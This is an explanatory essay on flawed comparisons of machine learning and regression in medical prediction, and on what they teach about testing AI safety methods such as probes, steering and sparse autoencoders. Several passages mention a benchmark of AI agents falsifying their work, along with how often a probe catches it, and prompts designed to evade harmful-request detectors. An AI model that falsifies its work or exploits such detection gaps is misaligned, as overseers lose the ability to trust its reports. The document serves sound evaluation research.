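# What reviews of machine learning versus regression in medicine teach about testing claims for AI safety methods

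## What do medical prediction models and AI safety methods have in common?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that estimates a patient's chance of having or developing a condition from two or more measurements. Doctors use these models to decide whom to refer for tests and whom to treat. QRISK3, for example, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and British general practitioners consult it when they consider prescribing statins. Riley and colleagues report in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that researchers publish thousands of these models every year. Until about a decade ago, most were built with regression, a family of fairly simple statistical methods. Machine learning has since become a popular alternative, and many papers report that it predicts better. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic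 review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, found that the average advantage disappeared in comparisons at low risk of bias, meaning those whose results reviewers judged unlikely to have been distorted by flaws in design, analysis or reporting.

Research on AI safety produces similar claims. A safety method is a technique for making an AI system safer, or for detecting, explaining or changing its unsafe behaviour. A paper that proposes one often reports that it outscores an older or simpler technique, and readers then have to judge whether the lead comes from the method itself or from how the comparison was set up.

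### A formula for lung nodules

A lung nodule is a round or oval spot, at most 3 cm across, that shows up on a chest scan. Most are harmless and some are cancers. The Mayo model, which its developers published in *The probability of malignancy in solitary pulmonary nodules* (1997), estimates the chance of cancer from six predictors: the patient's age, whether the patient has smoked, whether the patient has had cancer before, the nodule's diameter, whether its edge is spiky ("spiculation"), and whether it sits in an upper lobe. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in modelling the risk of benign and malignant lung nodules*, give the formula:

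x = −6.8272 + 0.0391 × age + 0.7917 × smoking + 1.3388 × earlier cancer + 0.1274 × diameter in mm + 1.0407 × spiculation + 0.7838 × upper lobe

probability of cancer = eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Yes-or-no items count as 1 or 0. For a 60-year-old who has smoked, has never had cancer, and has a smooth 15 mm nodule in an upper lobe, the sum x is about −0.99 and the probability is 27%. The probability would rise to 51% if the nodule had a spiky edge, and to 79% if it also measured 25 mm. The American College of Chest Physicians prefers watchful waiting below 5%, a needle biopsy from 5% to 65%, and surgery above 65%, according to *The Value of a Seven-Autoantibody Panel Combined with the Mayo Model*. Surgery would therefore be the preferred option for this patient if the nodule were spiky and 25 mm.

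The Mayo formula is a case of logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. For any number of predictors x₁ to xₚ, it has the form

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ))

where β₀ is a constant and each remaining β is the weight of one predictor. Fitting the model usually means choosing the weights under which the outcomes in the data would have been most probable. Each weight has a plain reading in terms of odds, the chance of cancer divided by the chance of no cancer. A spiky edge multiplies the odds by e^1.0407, or about 2.8, and each extra millimetre multiplies them by about 1.14.

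That simplicity is also a restriction. In the Mayo formula, an extra millimetre counts the same whether the nodule grows from 5 to 6 mm or from 25 to 26 mm, and the same for smokers as for people who have never smoked. An analyst who suspects otherwise can add a curved term or an interaction (a term that lets the effect of one predictor depend on another), but has to think of it first. A flexible model learns both without anyone specifying them. Two common kinds are the random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and the neural network.

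Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, advise that machine learning needs a sample several times larger than a standard statistical model does. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, cite a study in which a random forest could need more than 20 times as many events (patients with the condition) per candidate predictor as logistic regression. The Mayo team built its formula on 419 patients. If 23% of them had cancer, as in the full group, there were about 96 events, or 16 for each predictor in the formula. If that was just enough for regression, a random forest that needed 20 times as many events would require about 1,900 patients with cancer, and therefore more than 8,000 patients in total.

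### How researchers score a model

A model that is too flexible for the amount of data it has will overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in the sample and predicts very well for the patients it was trained on but poorly for new ones. Logistic regression can also overfit if it has many predictors and few patients. Researchers therefore keep the training data, from which the model learns, separate from the evaluation set, which they hold back to score it. A division of the data into these two parts is called a split. A random split might put 70% of patients in the training data and 30% in the evaluation set. In cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into several parts, typically ten, trains the model on all but one, scores it on the remaining part, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring.

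Many methods also have settings that somebody must choose, such as the number of trees in a forest, and tuning is the search for settings that work well. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which sets reporting standards for clinical prediction models, requires that no patient in the evaluation data be used in training, in tuning or in choosing between models. Leakage occurs when information from the evaluation data reaches the training or tuning, and it makes scores too high. A researcher who uses all the patients to pick the most promising predictors, and only then splits the data, causes leakage even without training on the evaluation data. The term "validation data" is easy to misread, because it can mean the data for tuning in one paper and the data for the final score in another.

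Training also involves chance. A random forest draws random samples of patients, and a neural network starts from random weights. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. A second run with the same seed should repeat the first, while a new seed gives a somewhat different model and score.

The usual score is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Mayo model had an AUC of 0.83 on its training patients and 0.80 on the 210 patients in its evaluation set, a drop that could easily be chance in a group of that size. The AUC was much lower in external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from another time, place or source. Du and colleagues report an AUC of 0.653 in a Chinese population.

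AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 20 of them will have it. Suppose a programming error halved every probability from the Mayo formula. The patients' order and the AUC would stay the same, but the patient at 79% would now appear at about 39% and go for a biopsy instead of surgery. For this reason, Hu and colleagues warn against judging a model by small gains in AUC.

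To interpret a score, a researcher also needs a baseline, which is a simpler or existing method to compare the new one with. For flexible models in medicine, the baseline is usually logistic regression.

### Four kinds of claim about safety methods

Most current work on safety methods concerns language models, the large neural networks behind AI assistants. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many safety methods use these activations.

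One kind of claim is that a method detects bad behaviour, such as deception, or a harmful request from a user. The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. Probes are often logistic regressions, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Such a probe has the same form as the Mayo formula, but its inputs are activations instead of variables like age and diameter. It often has thousands of inputs instead of six, so it can easily overfit. As one check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is poor evidence that the activations encode the property.

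Probes, too, can have a good AUC without being useful alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents that use tools, a probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979. With its threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. An agent takes many turns a day, so an operator may well need a false-alarm rate as low as 1%.

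Other researchers claim they can steer a model, which means changing its behaviour while it runs, without retraining it. A common method starts with two sets of prompts, such as ones the model refuses and ones it answers. Researchers average the model's activations for each set, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations during later use. They might claim that this makes the model refuse harmful requests more often, and a natural baseline would be a written instruction to refuse them.

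A training method changes the model itself. In the best-known example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Someone who proposes a new method claims that models trained with it misbehave less than models trained the old way. Each score comes from one training run with one random seed, and a second run can be expensive for a large model.

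The remaining kind of claim is that a method explains a model's internals. A researcher may say that a certain circuit, a subset of the network's components and the connections between them, produces a certain behaviour. One test is to see how much of the full model's performance the circuit recovers by itself on a set of suitable queries. The sparse autoencoder belongs here too. It is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature will match an idea a person can recognise, such as the colour red. An encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ, and training in the standard version minimises

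‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A dictionary often has four to eight times as many features as each activation vector has numbers, and some designs let only 32 features be active at once.

These categories overlap. A probe's weights can serve as a steering direction, and a sparse autoencoder's features can serve as inputs to a detector. Such a detector is a direct alternative to logistic regression on the raw activations. Sparse autoencoders with better reconstruction scores have not reliably performed better on practical tasks.

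### What has to be equal

All of these claims, medical and AI alike, have the same form: method A scores higher than method B on data D. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) is an example. The paper has a language model adopt various personas, harmful and harmless, and extracts from the activations a few directions along which the personas differ. A is a probe that uses only the position along those directions, B is a probe that uses the raw activations, and D is a collection of datasets on deception and sycophancy. A generalised better across the datasets than B.

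For a result like this to mean that A is the better method, several things must be the same on both sides:

- Both methods face the same evaluation examples, and neither has met them during training, tuning or the choice of a final version.
- Both start from the same information. If a random forest sees laboratory results that the regression lacks, the difference in score may have nothing to do with forests. (Where the choice of information is itself the method, as with the persona directions, everything else has to match.)
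- The researcher prepares the data alike for both, with the same rule for discarding predictors, the same treatment of quantities such as age, and the same correction, if any, for a rare outcome.
- Both get comparable effort in tuning.
- The same score judges both, and two detectors work at the same rate of false alarms.

The first three conditions follow the five items that Christodoulou and colleagues used to judge whether a medical comparison was at risk of bias. The other two extend the same reasoning. Even when all the conditions are met, two equally good methods would seldom get exactly the same score, so A's lead has to be larger than a change of split, seed or evaluation examples could produce.

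It also remains a lead on D. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests with a baseline that uses only the words of the prompt. On prompts written to defeat keyword matching, the probes clearly beat the baseline. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

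Applying the medical finding to AI safety is an argument by analogy. Comparisons in the two fields have the same form, and those involving probes also share a formula and a score. But Christodoulou and colleagues studied predictions about patients and excluded studies with high-dimensional data, and a language model's activations are high-dimensional. Flexible methods might really perform better on such data, as they do on medical images and text. The reviewers also excluded papers that introduced a new modelling approach, whereas a typical paper on a safety method introduces one. This difference may well make biased comparisons a bigger problem in AI safety, since the inventor of a method has more reason to want it to win than a hospital team choosing between two existing programs. Whether the analogy holds depends on how safety methods have performed in tests against strong, simple alternatives.

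## What did the 2019 review of 71 medical studies find?

Christodoulou and colleagues asked whether flexible models predict better than logistic regression on the same clinical problem. On 8 August 2017 they searched Medline, a database of medical research, for articles from January 2016 onwards that mentioned both logistic regression and a machine-learning method. They found 927 articles, then discarded 802 after reading the title or abstract and another 54 after reading the full text, which left 71.

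A paper qualified if it developed a model to predict a yes-or-no outcome for individual patients and compared logistic regression with a flexible model on that task. The reviewers excluded models that made predictions about single images or signals, and models that used high-dimensional data. Their result therefore applies to data that fits in a spreadsheet, with a row for each patient and typically a few dozen columns of measurements, and not to scans or free text.

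The 2019 review also needed a boundary between regression and machine learning. It classed penalised regression, which shrinks the weights to reduce overfitting, as regression, although some researchers call it machine learning. It classed a single decision tree as machine learning, although a single tree is much cruder than a random forest.

The studies had a median of 1,250 patients, ranging from 72 to almost four million, and a median of 19 candidate predictors. The median share of patients who had the outcome was 18%. The median number of events per predictor was eight, which is not many for regression and very few for a random forest if forests can need 20 times as many as regression. Researchers tried neural networks in 26 of the studies, and in 22 of these the network had a single hidden layer (one layer of units between the inputs and the output), which is tiny by current standards.

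### Five signs of an unequal contest

The reviewers checked each comparison for five signs that it was unfair to one of the two methods. To illustrate them, suppose a hospital team compares how well a random forest and logistic regression predict which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days.

The team might go wrong in validation, when it scores the finished models. Suppose it tries 200 combinations of settings for the forest and reports the one with the highest AUC on the evaluation set. The reported forest is then the best of 200 on those particular patients, while the regression, which has no settings to tune, was scored only once. To pass this item, a paper had to make clear that the researchers built the model using only training data. If they used cross-validation, they also had to repeat every step of the model building in each round, including any choice of predictors.

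Another sign is that the researchers used the data to select predictors for only one method. Our team has 40 measurements on each patient. It gives the forest all 40, but before fitting the regression it keeps only the six that correlate best with readmission. The reviewers counted only selection done before modelling, so they did not mark a study down for using a method that drops predictors during fitting.

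The team might also handle continuous measurements differently for the two methods. It could enter age into the regression as "under 65" or "65 and over" but give the forest the age in years. The regression would then make no distinction between patients aged 66 and 90, but a large one between patients aged 64 and 66. Here too, the reviewers ignored differences that are part of the method, such as the cut-off points that a decision tree derives from the data.

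The two methods may also start from different lists of predictors. For example, a team might fit the regression to the seven variables of an old risk score and give the random forest those seven plus a new blood test.

The last item concerns rare outcomes. Suppose only 5% of patients return within 30 days. A classifier can then reach 95% accuracy by predicting that nobody will, so some researchers discard patients without the outcome until the two groups are equal in size. If our team does this for the forest but not for the regression, the comparison fails this item. Here the flaw probably hurts the forest, because it loses most of its training data and learns from a sample in which readmission is ten times as common as in reality. In one of the 71 studies, the outcome rate was 1%, and the researchers deleted nearly all their data to balance the groups.

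The reviewers counted any difference in how the two models were treated, whichever model it favoured. They answered each of the five items with "no", "unclear" or "yes", and a comparison counted as low risk only if all five answers were "no". A single "unclear" put it in the high-risk group. A team that did everything properly but did not report which patients it had used for tuning would therefore be placed in the same group as a team that tuned on its evaluation set.

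Validation was the most common problem, rated "unclear" or "yes" in 119 of the 282 comparisons. The treatment of continuous measurements was rated this way in 44 comparisons, the selection of predictors in 39, different lists of predictors in 14, and different corrections for rare outcomes in 5. Other reviewers have since adopted the scheme. In *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, for example, nine of 12 studies passed all five items.

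### How large was the advantage?

The 282 comparisons came from 58 papers. The other 13 papers did not contain a usable pair of AUCs. To average results across studies, the reviewers first converted each AUC to a different scale:

logit(AUC) = ln(AUC / (1 − AUC))

The fraction in the brackets is a kind of odds. A model with an AUC of 0.75 ranks three pairs of patients correctly for every pair it gets wrong, so its odds are 3 and its logit(AUC) is ln 3, or 1.10. The conversion is used because an AUC cannot exceed 1, which makes a gain of 0.05 harder to achieve at 0.94 than at 0.60, while the logit has no upper limit. The formula that turns the Mayo model's sum into a probability also converts a logit back to an AUC: AUC = 1 / (1 + e^−logit).

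The reviewers then subtracted the regression's logit(AUC) from the flexible model's and averaged the differences. They gave more weight to comparisons with larger evaluation sets and adjusted for the fact that several comparisons often came from one paper. Across all 282 comparisons, flexible models led by an average of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages that fit the data) from 0.12 to 0.38. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, a lead of 0.25 gives the flexible model an AUC of about 0.79.

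This lead came entirely from the comparisons at high risk of bias. In those 137, flexible models were ahead by an average of 0.34, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.47. A difference of 0.34 multiplies the odds of ranking a pair correctly by e^0.34, or 1.40. If a regression has an AUC of 0.75, it ranks 3 pairs correctly for every wrong one, while the flexible model ranks 4.2, which is an AUC of 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was 0.00, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.18. Compared with the same regression, the flexible model would also have an AUC of 0.75, with an interval from about 0.71 to 0.78.

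The same difference in logit(AUC) is a smaller difference in AUC when regression already does well. If machine learning leads by 0.34 on the logit scale, its AUC is 0.68 when regression's is 0.60, but only 0.93 when regression's is 0.90.

Christodoulou and colleagues also broke the results down by type of model. The table below gives the average difference in logit(AUC), the number of comparisons in brackets, and the AUC a flexible model would have if regression scored 0.75. A support vector machine classifies patients using the boundary that best separates those with the outcome from those without it. "Other" consists mostly of boosted trees, which are sequences of decision trees where each tree corrects the errors of those before it.

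| Flexible model | Low risk of bias | AUC | High risk of bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | −0.34 (16) | 0.68 | 0.05 (26) | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.06 (39) | 0.76 | 0.41 (20) | 0.82 |
| Support vector machine | 0.03 (17) | 0.76 | 0.33 (26) | 0.81 |
| Neural network | −0.12 (27) | 0.73 | 0.71 (25) | 0.86 |
| Other | −0.09 (46) | 0.73 | 0.31 (40) | 0.80 |
| All | 0.00 (145) | 0.75 | 0.34 (137) | 0.81 |

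In the low-risk group, single trees did worse than regression and the other four types of machine learning did about as well as it, so the average would not favour machine learning even without single trees. Every type did better against regression in the high-risk group. The difference between groups was largest for neural networks, which were slightly behind regression in the low-risk group and far ahead of it in the high-risk group.

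Part of the explanation may be that when a paper had no validation, the reviewers had to use the AUC on the training data, which favors whichever model overfits more. All such comparisons fell in the high-risk group.

### What the papers left out

The reviewers also recorded how well researchers had described and tested their models. In 48 of the 71 studies (68%), the validation of at least one model was unclear or possibly biased. The most common reason, in 27 studies, was that a reader could not tell which patients the researchers had used for tuning. Ten studies had no validation for at least some models, and in five the researchers had optimised a model on the same data they used to evaluate it. Twenty-nine studies relied on a single random split, so their scores depended partly on how the patients happened to be divided.

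In 56 studies (79%), the researchers did not address calibration. *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies* (Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2023) found that calibration measures were also missing for 494 of 522 machine-learning models in later papers.

Only one study assessed whether its models would lead to better decisions. It used decision curve analysis, which weighs the benefit of treating patients who have the condition against the harm of treating those who do not. Without this analysis, it is hard to tell how much a gain in AUC matters. A rise from 0.75 to 0.78 might change the treatment of many patients or almost none, depending on whether it changes the predicted risks of patients near the threshold at which doctors act.

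Some of the reported numbers could not have been right. One paper gave its logistic regression an AUC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, but also a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 87%, meaning that 84% of patients with the condition scored above a cut-off and 87% of patients without it scored below. If both figures hold for the same data, and we randomly pair a patient who has the condition with one who doesn't, the patient with the condition scores higher in at least 0.84 × 0.87, or 73%, of pairs, so the AUC must be at least 0.73. An error like this greatly inflates a rival method's apparent advantage. The 0.52 was the lowest regression AUC among the 282 comparisons.

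### Did the flaws create the advantage?

The results suggest that flexible models looked better because the comparisons were unfair. The confidence intervals of the two groups do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. But nobody randomly assigned researchers to make careful or careless comparisons, so the two groups may differ in other ways that affect the result.

They certainly differ in size. The supplement to the review rates every study on the five items, and 13 of the 71 have a clean record on all of them. The median size of those 13 is 12,447 patients. Among the others it is 1,037. (The match with the two groups of comparisons is not exact, because a study with one flawed comparison may also have contributed sound ones.)

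The effect of this difference in study size is unclear. Flexible models need more data, so they should do relatively well in large studies. That would have favoured them in the low-risk group, which makes their failure to beat regression there stronger evidence against them. But AUCs from small studies fluctuate more. If researchers tend to publish the comparisons in which the new method came out ahead, small studies will contain the largest spurious leads, even when the validation is flawless. The small size of the high-risk studies, rather than the five flaws, could then explain part of the 0.34.

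The studies may also differ in other ways. Perhaps flexible models have a real advantage for certain diseases, and the researchers who study those diseases write worse methods sections. Christodoulou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate which factors influenced the difference in performance, and they recommend doing so by comparing scenarios on the same datasets. For instance, a researcher could tune a forest once on the training data and once on the evaluation set, with the same patients both times, and see how much the AUC changes. This would isolate the effect of the flaw, which comparing separate studies cannot do.

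The high-risk label also combines bad practice with bad reporting. Of the 48 studies flagged for a problem in validation, the supplement lists 23 as "yes" and 25 as "unclear", so more than half may have validated their models properly. The review does not give separate averages for the two groups. If flawed validation explains machine learning's lead, the lead should be larger in the comparisons marked "yes", unless most of the unclear ones were biased too. Anyone can check this with the ratings and analysis script that Van Calster, Ma and colleagues (2019) posted in *Data for: A systematic review showed no performance benefit of machine learning*.

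Comparisons at high risk of bias did not always favor machine learning. Seven of the studies had more than 100 predictors, and all 23 of their comparisons were at high risk of bias. The median difference in AUC was −0.005, a negligible lead for regression. Some researchers argue that flexible models show their strength only when there are very many predictors. This result doesn't support that argument, though it is only weak evidence against it because of the quality of the comparisons.

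### Was the low-risk group fair?

The five items leave out two important things, one of which is the quality of the regression. Researchers investigated curved terms in only seven of the 71 studies and mentioned interactions in eight, although a good statistician would often try both. In 20 studies, they cut some or all continuous measurements into categories, which throws information away. A comparison could still pass all five items if the researchers used the same categories for the flexible model.

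This omission favours the flexible models, so the average difference of zero is more impressive. Plain regression matched them, usually without any of these improvements. It is uncertain how much the improvements would have added. *Predicting hospital and emergency department utilization among community-dwelling older adults* compared several methods for patients who receive care at home. Regression with interactions and squared terms was not significantly better than basic regression for any outcome, and boosted trees did best by a small margin.

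The bias criteria also omitted tuning, so a comparison between an untuned random forest and a regression could still count as low risk of bias. This could put flexible models at a disadvantage. Of the 28 studies that used random forests, seven left the settings at the software's defaults, and only seven tuned them by a procedure that a reader could follow. Many studies also had few events per predictor, which hurts flexible models more than regression. The average difference of zero therefore reflects how these methods performed as medical researchers used them. The methods might have done better with expert tuning and far more data.

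### "No benefit" and "no evidence of benefit"

The review's title says it "shows no performance benefit of machine learning", but in the conclusion the reviewers report only that they found no evidence of superior performance. The difference matters because an imprecise study can fail to detect a benefit that exists.

To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers normally decide in advance on the largest difference that would be unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of 0.02 in AUC, the review would not show that the methods perform equally well, because with regression at 0.75, the low-risk interval runs from 0.035 below that to 0.032 above it. The interval for random forests alone is wider, from about 0.72 to 0.80. The data rule out an average gain as large as the 0.06 in the high-risk group, but not a gain of 0.03.

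The number of comparisons makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Researchers who try five flexible models on the same patients produce five comparisons, but their results tend to rise and fall together because all five models are compared with the same regression. An average difference of zero is also weak evidence about any single problem, because it would arise if flexible models never made a difference or if clear wins on some problems offset clear losses on others.

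In the accepted manuscript, Christodoulou and colleagues wrote that the two approaches had similar AUCs "when fair comparisons were made". In the journal version, this became "when comparisons were at low risk of bias", which is more accurate because a comparison can pass the five items without being fair in every respect. Later papers have tended to leave out the uncertainty in this result. For example, *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models for fertility treatment, gives the difference at low risk of bias as "nil", with no interval.

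In a 2025 paper, Hu and colleagues accept the review's result but doubt that research should focus on which method performs better. They object that the comparison uses only AUC and doesn't explore what causes the differences. They also point out that average AUCs can hide unstable predictions for individual patients. If a team repeated its whole procedure on a new sample of the same size from the same population, the new model might have the same AUC but give a patient a very different risk estimate. This happens with regression too when the sample is small, and Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of regression models for yes-or-no outcomes had fewer patients than the recommended minimum.

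Christodoulou and colleagues call for research into which problems suit which method. They suspect that the strength of the signal matters. Machine learning tends to do well on tasks such as handwriting recognition, where the input nearly determines the answer. But two patients with identical records often have different outcomes, and no model, however flexible, can predict the difference from those records.

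## When do flexible models beat regression?

Flexible models clearly beat regression on images and text. On tables of patient data they sometimes do better, but usually by no more than about 0.03 in AUC. Hu and colleagues list the conditions that favour flexible models: many patients, a strong signal, inputs such as scans, text or sensor readings, and predictors that interact or have curved effects. They argue that typical clinical data meet few of these conditions.

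### Why each condition matters

A flexible model needs data from many patients because it has more to estimate. A regression that treats the effect of age as a straight line estimates only one weight for age. A random forest has to estimate at which ages the risk rises and how steeply, so it overfits more easily.

When predictors carry little signal, a flexible model is more likely to overfit and has less room to improve on regression. In *A novel glycolipid composite index predicting cardiovascular disease in Chinese adults* (2026), no method predicted well from the available predictors. Regression had an AUC of 0.587, a random forest 0.582, and a deep neural network 0.574.

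Images are different because a single pixel means almost nothing on its own. Regression on raw pixels gives each position a fixed weight, so it cannot recognise the same tumour a centimetre further left. A neural network can look for the same pattern everywhere in the image. The meaning of heart tracings and doctors' notes also depends on how their parts are arranged. Researchers can combine the two approaches by using a network to turn an image into a list of features and fitting a regression to them. A probe works in much the same way, with a language model's activations as the features.

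Interactions help flexible models less than one might expect. Suppose a drug raises the risk of bleeding only in patients with weak kidneys. The risk is 50% for patients who have weak kidneys and take the drug, and 10% for everyone else. If the four combinations of kidney health and drug use are equally common, a regression without an interaction term, given plenty of data, would predict about 44% for patients with both risk factors, 16% for those with one, and 4% for those with neither. These probabilities are wrong, but the AUC is no lower, because the regression still ranks the high-risk group first. The order of the other three groups doesn't matter, since their true risks are equal. An interaction lowers regression's AUC only if it changes which patients should rank higher, for instance if a drug protects some patients and harms others.

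### How many patients do flexible models need?

In *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) started with three groups of patients: 1,282 with head and neck cancer, 1,731 with traumatic brain injury and 3,181 with minor head injury. They copied each group 6 to 20 times to make large artificial populations. They then fitted five kinds of model to each population and used each fitted model to generate new outcomes, so that every method would be tested on some data that suited it. They trained all five methods on samples of increasing size, 100 times per size, and scored them on the half of the population they had held back.

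Regression reached a stable AUC at roughly 20 to 50 events per predictor. Support vector machines, neural networks and random forests needed far more, and even above 200 their AUC on the training patients was misleadingly high. The winner depended mostly on which method had generated the outcomes. In the brain-injury data, regression beat the random forest with an AUC of 0.806 to 0.744 when a regression had generated the outcomes, but lost by 0.817 to 0.988 when a forest had generated them. The 0.988 is probably inflated, because copies of the same patient could land in both the training and test halves. A simulation can therefore favour either method, depending on how the data are generated.

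Silvey and Liu (2024), in *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data*, used 16 datasets with 70,000 to a million rows each. They trained four methods on growing samples and recorded the sample size at which each came within 0.02 of the AUC it reached on the full dataset. One of the four was XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees.

| Method | Median patients needed | Average events per predictor |
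|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 696 | 11 |
| Random forest | 3,404 | 231 |
| XGBoost | 9,960 | 205 |
| Neural network | 12,298 | 342 |

With all the data, XGBoost came first or tied for first on 14 of the 16 datasets, and regression trailed it by an average of 0.028. This is a real advantage for flexible models, even though Silvey and Liu did not tune them. However, eight of the datasets are artificial, generated from smaller real ones. Judging by their names and sizes, these are the seven with exactly a million rows and one on breast tumours. XGBoost's average lead is 0.044 on those eight and only 0.012 on the other eight.

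Silvey and Liu also found that models need fewer patients when the signal is stronger. By their formula, XGBoost needs about 40% fewer patients on a problem where it can reach an AUC of 0.80 than on one where it can reach 0.70. But flexible models needed more data on the problems where they improved more on regression. Where XGBoost's AUC was at least 0.05 higher than regression's, XGBoost needed about three times as much data as on other problems, and the random forest needed about 12 times as much.

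These studies measured each method against its own ceiling, so their results do not show that flexible models lose whenever data are scarce. On the breast-tumour data, regression levelled off at 0.682 and came close to that with 558 patients. The forest needed 17,383 patients to get within 0.02 of its ceiling of 0.780, but it must have overtaken regression well before then. To choose between two methods, a researcher needs to know the sample size at which one overtakes the other, and neither study reports this as its main result.

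### Medical comparisons since 2019

The largest recent review, *Comparison of machine learning models with conventional statistical methods* (Nayebirad et al., 2025), included 59 studies of percutaneous coronary intervention, in which a doctor widens a narrowed heart artery, usually with a stent. From each study with usable figures, the reviewers took the best flexible model and the best regression or established risk score. Flexible models did better on all five outcomes, from 0.81 against 0.77 for bleeding to 0.85 against 0.75 for major cardiac events. None of the differences was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the methods are equal, because the reviewers averaged each group of models separately before comparing them. That ignores that the models came from the same studies and makes a real difference harder to detect.

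The reviewers separated fair from unfair comparisons only by whether both methods had used the same predictors. For deaths after a year or more, flexible models led regression by 0.03 with the same predictors and by 0.06 with different ones. For earlier deaths and kidney injury, the lead was no smaller with the same predictors. They did not calculate separate averages by risk of bias, which was high in 69% to 93% of the studies, depending on the outcome.

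*Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made no such separation. It reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will remain dependent on others even after surgeons reopen the blocked artery. Four regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and eighteen flexible models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). Most of the models came from different studies with different patients, and the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias in the analysis. Study size also seems to have mattered a great deal, since the 0.98 came from a study of 45 patients and the 0.65 from one of 1,301.

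Guo, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches*, found that machine learning outperformed the alternatives by an average of 0.09 (interval 0.05 to 0.13) in 12 studies of seriously narrowed heart arteries. But 11 of those studies compared machine learning with older risk scores and the other with expert readers, and two of the 12 "machine learning" models were logistic regressions. The result therefore shows that new models beat old ones, but provides little evidence that flexibility helped. Guo and colleagues got similar results after excluding studies at high risk of bias. This does not solve the problem, because their tool for rating bias covers how well researchers built each model, not whether the comparison was fair.

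*Developing machine learning models to improve cardiovascular risk prediction* (2026) compared risk models for people with HIV. A random forest scored 0.707 and the old Framingham risk score 0.661, but a new logistic regression scored 0.701, so most of the forest's lead over Framingham came from fitting a new model. When the researchers trained only on patients with HIV, a smaller group, regression fell to 0.643 but the forest stayed at 0.707.

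Large studies that test both methods on the same people avoid many of these problems. *High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure* (2025) used about 400 measurements on 478,000 people in the UK Biobank. XGBoost and Cox regression, which predicts the time until an event, both scored 0.83 for women. For men, XGBoost scored 0.79 and Cox regression scored 0.80. The sample was still not large by the standards of van der Ploeg and colleagues, because only 7,107 people developed heart failure, which is about seven events per predictor for women and 11 for men. *Quantifying the Predictive Power of Social Determinants of Health* (2026) predicted cardiovascular disease over ten years. XGBoost scored 0.727, only slightly higher than Cox regression at 0.718, and a random forest scored 0.709.

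### Models pretrained on other tables

The flexible models discussed so far are trained from scratch on each new dataset. TabPFN, a neural network from the company Prior Labs, has already been trained on millions of artificial tables. A researcher gives it the patient data as a prompt, as with a language model, and it returns predictions without further training. This could overturn the rule that small datasets call for regression, because the network has learned from the artificial tables what relations in tables tend to look like.

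Some small studies fit this idea. *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease using TabPFN* (2026) compared methods using the same ten predictors and the same splits. TabPFN scored 0.822, a random forest 0.787 and logistic regression 0.728, but the scores varied so much between splits that the order is uncertain.

In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026) cite 21 earlier clinical studies. TabPFN did best in seven, other methods did best in seven, and the result depended on the task in the remaining seven. In their own test, they compared TabPFN version 2.5 with 12 tuned methods on 12 tasks, with 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the strongest rival on two tasks and lost on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. This comparison favored the rivals, because the researchers picked the strongest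 of the 12 on each task by its score on the test patients. The strongest rival was a form of boosted trees on 11 tasks and was never logistic regression.

Newer versions seem to follow the same pattern. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 scored slightly higher than XGBoost on standard datasets for diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). On MIMIC and eICU, two large collections of intensive-care records, it scored about 0.03 lower than XGBoost.

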